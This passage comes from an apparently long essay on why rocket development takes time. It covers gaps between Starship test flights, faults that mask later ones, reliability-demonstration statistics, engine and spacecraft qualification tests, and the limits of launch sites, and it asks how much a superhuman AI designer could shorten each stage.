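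Most of these explanations come from SpaceX, and outsiders usually can't check them. The column for the furthest point also makes Starship look slower to reach orbit than it was. Until Flight 14, SpaceX aimed just short of orbit so that a ship whose engines wouldn't restart would still fall into the sea.

The 14 gaps between Starship's 15 flights average 93 days. It flew twice in 2023, four times in 2024, five times in 2025, and four times in 2026 by the end of November. SpaceX had hoped to move faster. In November 2024, the manager of its Texas launch site spoke of up to 25 launches in 2025 and of catching a ship within six months, but the catch took two years.

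Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026) dates the catch to 14 November 2026. The booster had been due to return to the same tower minutes after launch. A company spokesman first said that the booster had detected a guidance problem and diverted to sea, according to *SpaceX says Starship Flight 15 booster aborted 'chopsticks' landing catch*. The next day Elon Musk blamed a shortage of fuel. In a post quoted in Hot Air's *Here's Why the Flight 15 Booster Catch Was Abandoned* (2026), he wrote that the engines had slightly underperformed and that the booster lands with almost nothing left in its tanks. His remedies were more consistent engines and a software change to end the booster's first burn about one second earlier.

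Changing a cut-off time by one second takes almost no design work, but SpaceX will still have to fly another booster to find out whether the change is enough. Tesla Mag's *Starship vol 16* (2026) reports that on 1 December SpaceX was still analysing the cause, and that neither SpaceX nor the US aviation regulator had published a date for Flight 16. *Первый в истории запуск Starship из Флориды пройдёт по уникальному сценарию* (2026) reports that in October SpaceX's vice-president for launch had described a plan to fly it from Florida by the end of the year.

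### How early failures hid later ones

By the end of 2024, three ships in a row had survived re-entry, and SpaceX wanted to learn how much of the heat shield it could remove and which new tiles worked best. It planned to continue these trials on Flight 7 with a redesigned ship, Version 2. But the ship vibrated several times more strongly in flight than in ground tests. Its plumbing leaked, a fire started, and SpaceX lost contact about eight and a half minutes after launch.

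SpaceX altered the fuel lines, fired the next ship on the ground for 60 seconds at several thrust levels, and launched it on Flight 8, 49 days after the loss. SpaceX said these changes worked, but the ship failed at almost the same point because propellants mixed and ignited after a fault in one engine. On Flight 9 the ship completed its ascent burn, but then part of the system that pressurizes the fuel tank broke, and the ship was tumbling when it reached the atmosphere.

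This is an example of masking, because the three ships carried heat-shield experiments but failed before they could return useful results. SpaceX's next controlled re-entry after Flight 6 came 280 days later, on Flight 10. However fast its heat-shield engineers worked, they would have had no new flight data to use in the meantime.

Launching several copies at once would have done little to shorten that wait. If SpaceX had launched ten identical ships on the day of Flight 7, and the vibration came from the design, all ten would probably have leaked. Engineers would not have found the weak part in the fuel tank, because no ship would have flown long enough to break it. When each of three design faults ends a flight before the next can appear, finding them takes three rounds of launches, and a fourth is needed to get past them. SpaceX needed 222 days to go from Flight 7 to Flight 10.

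Copies do help when a fault varies from one unit to the next. If each ship has an even chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of three gets through is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

The failure on Flight 8 could have been of this kind, since SpaceX traced it to hardware in a single engine. If SpaceX had flown two more ships that day, it might have discovered the fuel-tank fault in March instead of May. That would have saved one of the three rounds but used two extra rockets.

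Flying different designs together would have helped only if someone had already suspected the right parts, as a superhuman designer might have. After Flight 9, SpaceX's engineers reproduced the broken part's failure on the ground under flight conditions, so in principle they could have found the problem without a launch. But they would have needed to know which part to test and what loads to apply, which was also the difficulty with the Shuttle engine's nozzle.

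SpaceX could also have kept flying the older ship to test heat shields while it fixed the new one's ascent, but it had already retired the older ship after Flight 6. Version 2 was supposed to be better, yet it brought back failures during ascent, which later flights of the old design had survived.

Version 3 did the same to the booster in 2026. The tower had caught three earlier boosters. Speck (2026), in *SpaceX unleashes upgraded Starship rocket in 12th test flight after eight-month pause*, reports that SpaceX didn't attempt a catch on Flight 12 because it was the first flight of a heavily redesigned vehicle. That booster flew well for most of the ascent but couldn't restart enough engines to come back, so the flight wasn't a fair test of the landing burn. According to Scientific American's *SpaceX launches Starship on successful test flight* (2026), the next booster came back, but its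 landing burn failed. Flight 14's booster was the first of the new version to reach the water under control.

A flight that gets far enough can test many things at once. Scientific American's *SpaceX’s Starship Succeeds in Final Test Flight of 2025* (2025) describes a ship with several patches of altered tiles and some tiles left off on purpose. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX painted some tiles white on Flight 13 to stand in for missing ones, and Musk said afterwards that the company had all the heat-shield data it needed. A single re-entry can test several such changes because altering a small patch of tiles seldom endangers the ship.

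### What filled the days between flights

The time between flights includes building, ground tests, repairs and waiting. SpaceX doesn't publish how long each takes, and they overlap, but some dates are known.

| Gap | Total days | Known dates within it |
|---|---|---|
| Flight 4 to 5 | 129 | SpaceX considered the rocket ready around day 60, then waited mainly for a launch licence |
| Flight 9 to 10 | 91 | Launch originally due on day 33, before a ship exploded on its test stand |
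| Flight 12 to 13 | 63 | SpaceX had explained the last flight's problems by day 52; launch due on day 55 |
| Flight 13 to 14 | 66 | Booster reached the pad on day 58 |
| Flight 14 to 15 | 46 | Ship's static fire on day 29 |

The dates for the gap before Flight 13 come from *SpaceX targets July 16 for Starship Flight 13* (Dinner, 2026) and *SpaceX will launch Starship, the world's largest rocket* (Wall, 2026). Wall expected a launch on 16 July, but it took place eight days later. The date for Flight 14's booster comes from *SpaceX’s Super Heavy booster arrives at pad* (Spaceflight Now, 2026).

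Construction rarely determines the time between Starship flights, because SpaceX builds several vehicles at once. The exceptions are when it loses a vehicle or introduces a new version. Flight 12 came 221 days after Flight 11, and in that time SpaceX introduced a new booster, ship, engine and pad. It also scrapped the first Version 3 booster after damaging it in a test.

Building ahead can delay fixes, because workers have often finished most of the next vehicle by the time a flight reveals a fault. They can replace a valve or add a vent, but a change to the tanks or the main structure may have to wait for a later vehicle. Musk wrote after Flight 15 that the early Version 3 vehicles were already out of date, because SpaceX had better ones in production or on the test stand. A faster AI designer would have new drawings ready sooner, but it couldn't change structures that were already welded.

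Every vehicle also has its own ground tests. Before Flight 8, Booster 15 had two tests with very cold liquid in its tanks, to check its strength, and a static fire, according to Next Spaceflight. SpaceX fired it on the ground again before its second launch. The ship for Flight 15 had its static fire 17 days before launch. SpaceX probably spent that time on inspection, moving the stages to the pad, stacking them and waiting for a suitable date, and little of that is design work.

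The shortest gap, 37 days, came between Flights 5 and 6. SpaceX had already built the next rocket, and the previous flight had gone well enough to require few changes. If every gap had been 37 days, the 15 flights would have taken 518 days instead of 1,303, about 2.5 times as fast. This is a rough estimate of the time that instant investigation and redesign might have saved with the same factory and pads. It probably overstates the saving, because much of the time above 37 days went on licences, destroyed hardware and the new pad. But some of the 37 days must also have gone on thinking, and the estimate doesn't count that time as saved.

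Nothing in physics requires 37 days either. SpaceX launches Falcon 9 rockets several times a week. But those rockets are copies of a settled design, many with used boosters, and SpaceX doesn't have to learn from one launch before attempting the next.

### What SpaceX told investors

When SpaceX applied in 2026 to sell shares to the public, it had to describe Starship's prospects in a document for which it could be held legally liable. Telegraph India's *SpaceX invests over $15 billion in Starship in push for airline-like rocketry* carries a Reuters account of a confidential draft of that document. SpaceX had spent more than $15 billion on Starship, against roughly $400 million to develop Falcon 9. Its space business spent $3 billion on research and development in 2025, all of it on Starship, up from $1.8 billion in 2024.

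Three billion dollars a year is about $8 million a day, whether or not anything flies, so the 46 days before Flight 15 cost nearly $380 million. SpaceX therefore has a strong reason to shorten the gaps between flights wherever money can do it. The time that remains is probably not just slack, though some of it could come from poor organisation.

The spending rose by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while the number of flights rose from four to five. The number of flights is a poor measure of what the money bought, since much of it went to Version 3 and to things that hadn't flown yet. But these figures fit the view that adding resources doesn't proportionally speed up a sequence of test flights.

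According to the draft, SpaceX planned to start launching its new Starlink satellites in the second half of 2026 and could eventually fit up to 60 on one Starship. It met that date with Flight 14, which carried 26. *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* (Dinner, 2026) reports another 26 on the following flight. In the longer term, the company plans thousands of launches a year. Analyst Chris Quilty told Reuters before the 2026 flights that nobody yet knew whether SpaceX could fly Starship repeatedly.

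The risk section is more cautious than Musk's public statements. Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* quotes a warning that any failure or delay in Starship's development, launch cadence or reuse would delay or limit the company's growth. SpaceX also conceded that refuelling in orbit was complex and that it had not yet demonstrated it. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, says many of the risks to its forecasts are "beyond our control". Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings don't show how likely SpaceX thinks a delay is.

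### Falcon 1 and the Falcon 9 landings

Falcon 1 shows masking on a smaller scale. The first rocket caught fire seconds after launch in March 2006 because a corroded nut had let fuel leak. The second flew a year later and reached the upper-stage burn, but oxygen sloshing in the tank helped throw it out of control. SpaceX added baffles to the tank. The third rocket failed during stage separation, and the fourth reached orbit in September 2008. SpaceX could not have learned about the sloshing from the first flight, which lasted less than a minute.

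Falcon 9 then reached orbit on its first launch, in June 2010. It used the same family of engines as Falcon 1, and the same team had already learned how to separate stages and steer an upper stage in space. SpaceX told NASA that it had spent about $90 million on Falcon 1 and $300 million on Falcon 9. Reuters gives $400 million for Falcon 9 alone, which is close to SpaceX's total for both rockets. NASA checked SpaceX's figures and estimated in 2011 that developing Falcon 9 in NASA's traditional way would have cost about $4 billion. That estimate came from a cost model based on past programmes, so nobody knows whether NASA would have spent that much.

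The landing attempts cost even less, because SpaceX made them with Falcon 9 boosters that had already finished launching a customer's payload. It began restarting the boosters' engines after launch in September 2013, and the first attempts ended in the sea. In January 2015 a booster reached a landing platform but hit it hard because the hydraulic fluid that moved its steering fins had run out, so SpaceX loaded more. In April the next one touched down but fell over because a sticking valve had made the engine slow to respond. A booster finally landed successfully on 21 December 2015, 27 months after the first controlled descent.

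Some of those months went to investigating a launch failure rather than to landing. Customers had paid for most of the flights, and a failed landing destroyed a booster that any other company would have thrown away, so SpaceX could afford many tries without building rockets specially for them. Starship began to gain this advantage with Flight 14. If it carries working satellites each time, SpaceX can keep testing the booster's return and the heat shield without charging the whole launch to development.

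SpaceX also kept changing Falcon 9 in service for years after it first reached orbit. The current version appeared in May 2018, almost eight years after the first launch, and earlier versions flew 56 times in all.

### Programmes that analysed longer and flew less

NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), which sends the Orion capsule to the Moon, is an example of the other approach. New Glenn, a large rocket from Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin, is a less strict example. Both reached orbit on their first launch. The table measures time from each rocket's public announcement, except for Falcon 1, where it starts from SpaceX's founding.

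| Rocket | Start | First reached orbit | Years | Launches needed | Reported development cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1 | 2002 | Sep 2008 | 6 | 4 | about $90 million |
| Falcon 9 | 2005 | Jun 2010 | 5 | 1 | about $300 million |
| SLS | 2011 | Nov 2022 | 11 | 1 | about $24 billion |
| New Glenn | 2016 | Jan 2025 | 8 | 1 | at least $2.5 billion |
| Starship | 2016 | Sep 2026 | 10 | 14 | more than $15 billion |

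SpaceX and Blue Origin announced Starship and New Glenn in the same month, September 2016. New Glenn reached orbit 20 months before Starship, possibly for much less money, but the companies' different goals weaken this as evidence against flying early. Starship came within a small extra burn of orbit on its third flight, in March 2024, ten months before New Glenn flew. SpaceX then spent two and a half years working mainly on recovering both stages. Blue Origin recovers only the booster, which it first did on New Glenn's second flight, in November 2025, so it doesn't need a heat shield that can bring an upper stage home.

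The costs aren't comparable either. New Glenn's figure is an old public estimate from Bezos. Starship's predates its first orbit but includes work on reuse, which SLS doesn't attempt. SLS also started with leftover Shuttle engines, which had been fired and flown for decades, and with boosters derived from the Shuttle's. It still flew about five years late. Congress set its budget year by year and favoured existing contractors, so much of the delay may have been unrelated to how NASA divided its effort between analysis and flight.

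Survivorship bias makes the fly-early approach look more reliable than it is. Musk has said that SpaceX had little money left after three failed Falcon 1 launches and would probably have closed after a fourth failure. Astra Space, another American company that launched small rockets early and often, retired its rocket after two successes in seven flights. Long analysis doesn't guarantee success either. Japan developed its H3 rocket in the conventional way, and the first one failed in March 2023 when its second-stage engine didn't ignite.

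The table can't show which approach is faster, because it covers only five rockets and they differ in so many ways. But the two approaches leave different amounts of work for a superhuman designer to speed up. After Flight 7, SpaceX changed the ship and launched another within 49 days, and much of that time went on physical work. NASA needed two years to explain the damage to Orion's heat shield, and SLS didn't fly again until April 2026, nearly three and a half years after its first launch. Some of those two years went on heating samples in arc jets, but if a designer had suggested trapped gas as the cause in the first week, NASA would have known which samples to heat.

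## Qualification and life tests: proof that takes a fixed number of trials or hours

After developers have fixed every fault they know about, they still have to convince customers, regulators and crews that a rocket will work. A perfect designer could in principle remove every fault without any tests, but a few successful tests would not be enough to show that the design was reliable. An engine that fails on average once in 50 firings would still get through ten firings without a failure 82% of the time, so ten successes do little to distinguish it from an engine with no faults.

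### How many successes are enough

Engineers can calculate how many successes they need if they assume that every trial has the same chance of success, R, and that one result doesn't affect another. The chance of n successes in a row is then Rⁿ. If R is the reliability they want to show, a design that falls short of it has less than this chance of passing. They choose n so that the chance is no larger than 1 − C, where C is the confidence they want:

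Rⁿ = 1 − C

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Showing 99% reliability at 90% confidence takes 230 trials without a failure (ln(0.1)/ln(0.99) = 229.1, rounded up). Showing 99.9% reliability at 95% confidence takes 2,995 failure-free trials (ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) = 2,994.2, rounded up).

| Reliability to show | 50% confidence | 90% confidence | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 22 | 29 |
| 99% | 69 | 230 | 299 |
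| 99.9% | 693 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

Demonstrated reliability is the success rate that the test results support at a stated confidence. It can be far below the true rate. After 22 successful tests, a flawless engine has demonstrated only 90% reliability at 90% confidence, and this figure would be the same whoever designed the engine.

The engine also has to be much more reliable than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true reliability is 99%, it has only a 10% chance of completing 230 firings without a failure. At 99.9%, the chance is 79%. One failure raises the number of trials needed to show 99% reliability at 90% confidence from 230 to 388.

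Unlike rounds of development, these trials can run at the same time. With enough engines and stands, a programme could run all 230 in a week. At 24 firings a week, the highest rate observers reported for Raptor, 230 firings take about ten weeks and 2,995 take nearly two and a half years. A rocket that flies three times a week needs about 18 months for 230 launches and 19 years for 2,995.

The formula holds only for independent trials of an unchanged design under the same conditions. A test of 230 firings reveals little about how engines differ if it uses only one engine, and little about wear if it fires each engine only once. A shared cause, such as the bad welding wire in the Shuttle's nozzles, can make many units fail together. If engineers change the design after trial 200, a strict count restarts at zero.

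### Evidence that reduces the number

Engineers seldom know nothing about a design before they test it. A Bayesian estimate starts with a probability for each possible value of the reliability and updates these probabilities after every trial. In one simple version, engineers treat their earlier evidence as equal to a successes. After n new successes, the probability that the reliability is above R is

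1 − R^(a + n)

If an older engine's record counts as 100 successful firings of a new engine, engineers need only 130 more successes to be 90% sure that the new engine is 99% reliable. But it is hard to decide how much the old record should count. If each old firing counts as half a new one, they need 200 successful old firings to get the same credit. The RL10B-2's poor start in flight suggests that it is easy to give an old record too much credit.

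Past experience can also count against the designer of a new rocket. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Guide ELV Probability Failure Analysis* replaced a more rigid proposal from October 2000, under which safety analysts would have assumed a 31% chance of failure for each of a rocket's first 15 flights and 10% for each of the next 15.

NASA accepts engineering reviews in place of some flights when it chooses rockets for uncrewed missions. For its most valuable payloads, NASA (2008) offers three ways to certify a rocket:

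- 14 consecutive successful flights, with a limited review of documents.
- Six successful flights, at least three of them consecutive, with a design review, audits and NASA's own checks of the company's analyses.
- Three successful flights, at least two of them consecutive, with an extensive technical evaluation that includes review boards for the vehicle's subsystems.

Fourteen successful flights demonstrate 95% reliability at 50% confidence, while three demonstrate only 79%. NASA therefore gives analysis a lot of weight. It notes that the calculation counts only whether each flight succeeded or failed, so the other evidence raises the real confidence well above 50%. A superhuman designer could produce the analyses for the third option very quickly, but every option for these payloads requires flights. NASA does allow cheaper, higher-risk payloads on a rocket's first flight. It revalidated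 the policy in May 2023.

Testing components separately can save a great deal of time. If a system needs all of its parts to work and they fail independently, its reliability is the product of theirs, so ten parts that are each 99.9% reliable make a system that is 99% reliable. Testing every part 230 times without a failure demonstrates 99% system reliability at 90% confidence, just as 230 tests of the whole system without a failure would. A valve can open and close 230 times on a bench in a day. But separate tests miss failures that arise when the parts affect one another, which are common in rocket engines.

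Another way is to test each unit for longer than it has to last. Engineers often describe lifetimes with a Weibull distribution, in which the chance of surviving for t service lives is

exp[−(t/η)^β]

Here η sets the typical lifetime and β describes the kind of failure. When β is below 1, most failures come early, usually from bad workmanship. When β is 1, failures are equally likely at any age, and when it is above 1, the parts are wearing out. Running each unit for k service lives cuts the number of units needed by a factor of k^β.

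For gradual wear (β = 3), running each unit for four lives cuts the number of units needed to demonstrate 99% reliability from 230 to four. For random failures (β = 1), the same test takes 58 units. If engineers expect wear and test only four units, but the failures are actually random, they have demonstrated only about 87% reliability.

Testing fewer units for longer doesn't always save time. When failures are random, ten engines run for one life each provide as much evidence as one engine run for ten lives, so a programme can finish sooner by buying more engines. When failures come from wear with β = 3, the single long test provides 100 times as much evidence, because none of the ten engines runs long enough to wear out.

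### How reliability grows during development

While engineers are still changing a design, they need a different model. In 1964, James Duane of General Electric noticed that the failure rates of several machines fell along similar curves as testing continued and engineers fixed what they found. Larry Crow, working for the US Army, later turned this into a statistical model that many engineers call Crow-AMSAA. The expected number of failures after n tests is

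N = λn^b

Here λ depends on how many faults the design starts with, and b on how well engineers remove them. If b is 1, the failure rate never improves. For an invented engine with λ = 1 and b = 0.5, the model gives:

| Firings so far | Failures so far | Chance that the next firing fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5% |
| 400 | 20 | 2.5% |
| 2,500 | 50 | 1% |

In the model with b = 0.5, halving the failure rate takes four times as many firings, because the common faults appear early and the remaining ones are rare. Murphy and colleagues report that in the F-1, J-2 and Shuttle engine programmes, the first 80% of development tests typically exposed 90% of the failures. The model gives 89%, though agreement at one point doesn't show that the whole curve fits.

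If a superhuman designer's engine started with a quarter as many faults (λ = 0.25), its failure rate would fall to 1% after about 156 firings instead of 2,500. Demonstrating 99% reliability at 90% confidence from new trials alone would still take at least 230 more firings, so proving the engine could take longer than developing it.

The Shuttle engine's record covers both the growth of its reliability and the proof of it. Rahman reproduces a chart from Rocketdyne, the engine's manufacturer, that plots the demonstrated reliability of one engine against the programme's total seconds of firing. Demonstrated reliability was 99.83% in May 2002, or about one failure in 590. Three such engines would all work 99.5% of the time. By 2005, ground firings totalled about 860,000 seconds, nearly eight times the amount before the first flight.

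Test time before the first flight was equivalent to only about 212 flight-length burns. Even if none had failed, 212 burns would have demonstrated 98.9% reliability at 90% confidence for one engine, or about 97% for three engines together. When NASA put two astronauts aboard, it therefore had to rely on engineers having understood and fixed the failures, as well as on the count of successes.

The later total also has a weakness, because the chart covers several versions of the engine. Those introduced in 1995 and 2001 had new high-pressure pumps, and hundreds of thousands of seconds of running with the old pumps are poor evidence about the new ones.

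### What an engine must do to qualify

For a typical engine with turbopumps, the standard by Murphy and colleagues requires testing at least four engines equivalent to the flight design, rather than hundreds of failure-free trials. At least two must be true qualification engines. One of the four must run for four service lives and the other three for two lives each. A service life includes every firing of the engine, from acceptance tests to its last flight.

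They also require one firing at least 10% longer than the longest planned burn, and operation 2% beyond the planned range of thrust and propellant mixture. The life tests have to cover the full range of conditions, so engineers can't build up hours at one comfortable setting. Afterwards, engineers take the engine apart and inspect every piece. If they find fatigue damage, testing of that engine has to continue to four lives, with further inspections to show that any cracks are growing slowly and predictably.

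Murphy and colleagues recommend listing everything the engine has to do and planning the fewest tests that cover the list, with enough repeats to show normal variation. They don't set a fixed number of tests. They acknowledge that their approach usually provides too few samples to prove reliability statistically, so they want substantial margins instead.

Their own calculation shows how much doubt remains. If all four engines pass, then at 50% confidence the share of engines that might fail within one service life is:

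| Kind of failure | β | Possible failures |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 10% |
| Random | 1 | 7% |
| Early wear-out | 3 | 0.8% |
| Later wear-out | 6 | 0.02% |

The 7% is consistent with the four engines' total of ten service lives, because 1 − 0.5^(1/10) is 6.7%. Murphy and colleagues conclude that high reliability also depends on quality control, acceptance tests and much more running time than four engines can provide. They consider running six engines for two lives each instead. This slightly improves the estimate for random failures but raises the possible rate for early wear-out from 0.8% to about 1.4%.

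For an expendable engine with a service life of five starts and 600 seconds, ten lives come to 50 starts and 6,000 seconds of firing. Some past programmes did less. In Rahman's list, two J-2 engines qualified with a combined 30 firings and 3,807 seconds, and at least four RD-180s with 25 firings and 4,618 seconds. Reusable engines need far more testing because their service lives are longer. The Shuttle engine, rated for 55 starts and 27,000 seconds, qualified long before this standard with 99 firings and 33,118 seconds. Testing it for ten lives would have taken 550 starts and 270,000 seconds, more than twice the total firing time before its first flight.

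If a failure forces engineers to modify the engine, the engine that failed no longer counts as one of the four, although the approving authority may still accept some of its results. Engineers also have to reassess a qualified engine, and perhaps test it again, after a change of supplier, factory or procedure. Murphy and colleagues warn that programmes often run engines at several sites at once to save time, and that a fault found late can then invalidate much of the work. Testing in parallel would be less risky for a designer that made fewer mistakes.

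### Vibration and vacuum tests for spacecraft

Spacecraft must survive a few minutes of violent launch and then years in a vacuum. In a vibration test, engineers bolt the spacecraft to a shaker and vibrate it along each of three axes. Under a widely used NASA standard, a qualification test lasts two minutes per axis, with twice the vibration energy expected at launch. An acceptance test lasts one minute per axis at the expected level. Before and after each run, engineers shake the spacecraft gently and compare its natural frequencies, because a shift may mean something has cracked or come loose. Engineers also expose large spacecraft to launch noise, reproduced by loudspeakers or horns.

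These runs take minutes, but the preparation and inspection take days or weeks. After a noise test of the James Webb Space Telescope in 2018, engineers found that screws and washers had come off its sunshield covers. They had to find the missing pieces and change how the fasteners locked.

Thermal-vacuum tests take much longer. Engineers put the spacecraft in a chamber, pump out the air, and cycle it between temperatures somewhat hotter and colder than they expect in space. Under the same NASA standard, a complete spacecraft goes through at least four cycles, with at least 24 hours at each extreme. That takes at least eight days, not counting the time spent pumping, heating and cooling.

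The Webb telescope spent about 100 days in its main cold test in 2017, much of it cooling down and warming up. In a vacuum, an object loses heat mainly by radiation, which is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. A surface at 40 kelvin, near Webb's working temperature, radiates about 1/3,000 as much heat as one at room temperature. Engineers can speed up the process with helium gas or extra cooling straps, but uneven cooling can damage delicate parts.

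### When the mission sets the length

Some tests take years because the hardware has to work for years. An ion thruster, which uses electric fields to accelerate charged atoms, produces very little thrust but can run for thousands of hours. As it runs, stray ions slowly wear away its metal grids. NASA began a life test of its NEXT ion thruster in June 2005 and ended it in 2014 with the thruster still working. By then the thruster had run for more than 51,000 hours, or nearly six years, and used over 900 kilograms of xenon.

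Six thrusters running for one year would have accumulated the same total hours, but none would have reached the later stages of wear. Engineers can instead measure wear early and extrapolate, which works if they know every process that matters and the rate of each stays predictable. A superhuman designer might extrapolate much better than people and could also look for designs that wear less.

The history of another type, the Hall thruster, suggests how that might happen. In a qualification test of more than 10,000 hours, engineers found that erosion of the thruster's walls had almost stopped after about 5,600 hours. Researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory later used simulations to show that the worn walls had taken a shape that let the magnetic field keep hot plasma away from them. Engineers then designed thrusters with this protection from the start. The simulations greatly reduced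 wear in later designs, but they relied on a long test to produce the surprising result they explained.

Long storage of very cold propellant also takes time to prove. Heat leaking into a tank boils some of the liquid away at a rate equal to

heat leak / heat needed to boil each kilogram

A heat leak of 100 watts boils off about 19 kilograms of liquid hydrogen a day, or 41 kilograms of liquid oxygen. Once the tank and its insulation have settled at a steady temperature, engineers can measure the boil-off rate in days or weeks and calculate the loss over six months. Slow damage to seals, insulation or refrigerators takes longer to measure. In December 2018 NASA sent 42 litres of liquid methane to the International Space Station. A refrigeration system prevented any loss for four months, so a three-month test would have been a success, but then the system failed and NASA had to vent the methane.

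Landings on Mars have to wait for the planets. Earth takes 365 days to orbit the Sun and Mars takes 687, so they return to the same relative position every

1 / (1/365 − 1/687) ≈ 780 days

Launch windows to Mars open about every 26 months. Spacecraft can leave at other times, but they need much more propellant. A typical flight takes about seven months, which leaves 19 months to study the landing, change the design, and build and test the next vehicle. If each landing exposes one new fault that only a redesign can fix, then even with instant design, three rounds take more than four years from the first launch to the third, plus the last flight to Mars.

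A developer can make better use of each launch window by sending several landers. If they arrive a few weeks apart, engineers can study the first landing and send new software to the rest, though they can't change a heat shield in flight. Engineers can also test some parts near Earth. In 2017 and 2018, NASA used small rockets to test the parachute for its Perseverance rover three times at high altitude, where the air is as thin as on Mars.

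Missing a launch window can turn a small repair into a long delay. NASA's InSight lander was due to leave for Mars in March 2016, but in December 2015 engineers found a leak in the vacuum container of its main instrument. They couldn't fix it in time, so InSight left in May 2018. An AI that designed the repair in an hour would have saved two years if the team could then have built and tested it within about three months.

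### Speeding up ageing

In an accelerated life test, engineers make hardware age faster by using more heat, load or speed than it will meet in service. For chemical ageing, they often use the Arrhenius equation. The speed-up from raising the temperature from T₁ to T₂ is

exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

E is the energy barrier that the reaction has to overcome, k is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvin. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a part ages about 65 times faster at 100 degrees Celsius than at 40, so 1,000 hours of testing represents more than seven years. If E is 0.4 electronvolts, the part ages only about 11 times faster, and the same test represents about 15 months. Engineers find E by testing at several temperatures, so they need some slower tests before they can trust the fast one.

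Accelerated tests can also change what fails. A bearing that turns slowly in service may wear because its oil film is too thin to keep the metal surfaces apart. Turning it faster can thicken the film and prevent the wear the test was meant to find. The arc-jet tests of Orion's heat shield misled engineers in a similar way. In other cases, the extra stress melts or breaks something that would have survived in service, and engineers waste time fixing it.

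The safest shortcuts skip time in which nothing relevant happens. An upper-stage engine may coast for hours between burns, and engineers need to know that it will restart after cooling down. Murphy and colleagues allow engineers to bring the engine to the right temperature with cold or warm gas instead of waiting through the whole coast. This works if the coast changes only the engine's temperature.

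### Freezing a design for astronauts

Each change to a design weakens the evidence from earlier tests, so improving a design makes its reliability harder to prove. If a company changes its rocket significantly after every 20 flights and counts only the flights of one version, it can never demonstrate more than 89% reliability at 90% confidence, even if no flight fails.

NASA faced this conflict when it prepared to put astronauts on Falcon 9, which SpaceX changed often. NASA required seven successful flights in the configuration that would carry the crew. Main Engine Cut Off's *NASA’s Launch Vehicle “Stable Configuration” Double Standard* (2018) quotes Patricia Sanders, the chair of NASA's safety advisory panel, on why NASA chose seven. She said the number had some statistical support, and that NASA wanted more than a few flights but few enough to complete in a reasonable time.

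Seven successful flights demonstrate 90% reliability at 50% confidence, or 72% at 90% confidence. NASA wanted the chance of losing the crew to be at most 1 in 270 per mission. Demonstrating that by flights alone, at 90% confidence, would take 621 missions without losing a crew. NASA therefore had to rely mainly on other evidence, including analysis, ground tests and the capsule's ability to escape from a failing rocket. The seven flights were more useful as a check that the final configuration had no common fault.

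The version meant for astronauts, Block 5, first flew on 11 May 2018. Klotz's *First Falcon 9 Block 5 Doesn’t Count For Commercial Crew Certification* reports that it had more than 100 upgrades. It still lacked the redesigned helium tanks that SpaceX was developing after a rocket exploded on the pad in 2016. Spaceflight Now's *New helium tank for SpaceX crew launches still waiting to fly* reports that NASA wouldn't start counting flights toward certification until the new tanks flew. At the time, SpaceX planned to introduce them on an uncrewed flight of its capsule in August and to carry astronauts as early as December.

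NASA wanted both a safety improvement and a stable design, so the improvement had to come first. At about 20 launches a year, SpaceX could have completed the seven flights in a little over four months. Astronauts didn't fly until May 2020, but much of that delay came from the capsule, which exploded in a ground test in April 2019 and also needed more parachute tests.

The same rule would delay a rocket much longer if it seldom flies. At two launches a year, seven flights take three and a half years. NASA didn't apply the rule to its own SLS, which carried astronauts on its second flight. This is a fair reason to call the rule a double standard, though NASA had overseen the SLS design far more closely and had decades of experience with its engines.

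Freezing the design can be sensible even when engineers see a way to improve it. Suppose a change would remove a fault that causes one failure in 200 flights, but one in 20 such changes introduces a new fault that causes one failure in five flights. On average, the change would add a 1% risk of failure per flight and remove only 0.5%. If a better designer introduced a new fault in only one change in 100, the added risk would fall to 0.2% and the change would be worth making, but NASA would still need a reason to believe that the designer's error rate was that low.

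SpaceX's frequent launches have since eased the conflict. SpaceNews reported in 2023 that the company and NASA used Starlink satellite launches to try changes before accepting them for crewed flights. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, said that engineers could study how a new component behaved in flight before using it on a crewed mission. Starlink launches also run at higher thrust than crewed ones, so a part that survives them has some margin when astronauts are aboard.

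## What limits a test site: hardware, stands, damage and permission

SpaceX could offer NASA seven flights of a frozen Falcon 9 design within months only because its factory, pads and crews already supported frequent launches. Every test site can run only so many tests in a given time, and a better designer doesn't directly raise that number. Each test needs a test article, a stand or pad, propellant, crew time, an area cleared of other people, and usually a permit, and the scarcest of these determines how often the site can test.

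### What each test uses up

A Starship launch takes roughly 5,000 tonnes of propellant, or 200 truckloads of 25 tonnes each. According to *Following the Loss of Ship 36, SpaceX now Focuses on Rebuilding Masseys* (Weber, 2025), SpaceX designed its second Texas pad to use around 450,000 gallons (1.7 million litres) of water per launch. The water protects the pad from the exhaust of 33 engines, so crews have less to repair before the next flight.

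A launch also uses land and airspace that other people need. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Mitigated Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision*, SpaceX evacuates the village near the Texas site for launches and landings and keeps visitors out of noise-sensitive places within four miles. The FAA closes the airspace.

For an invented launch site, the limits might look like this:

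| What a launch uses up | Supply | Launches a year |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | One new vehicle every 30 days | 12 |
| Pad | 21 days of repair and preparation per launch | 17 |
| Crew time | 15 days of work per launch | 24 |
| Permit | Fixed yearly limit | 25 |
| Closed safety zone | 60 closures a year, two per launch | 30 |
| Propellant | 200 truckloads per launch, 20 a day | 36 |

This site can launch 12 times a year. Doubling the factory's output raises that to only 17, because the pad becomes the limit. Adding a second pad then raises it to 24. After that, more staff and vehicles would add just one launch a year, because the permit allows only 25. These figures are maximums, and the site will launch less often if engineers have to study each flight before they can prepare the next.

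### When a test damages the site

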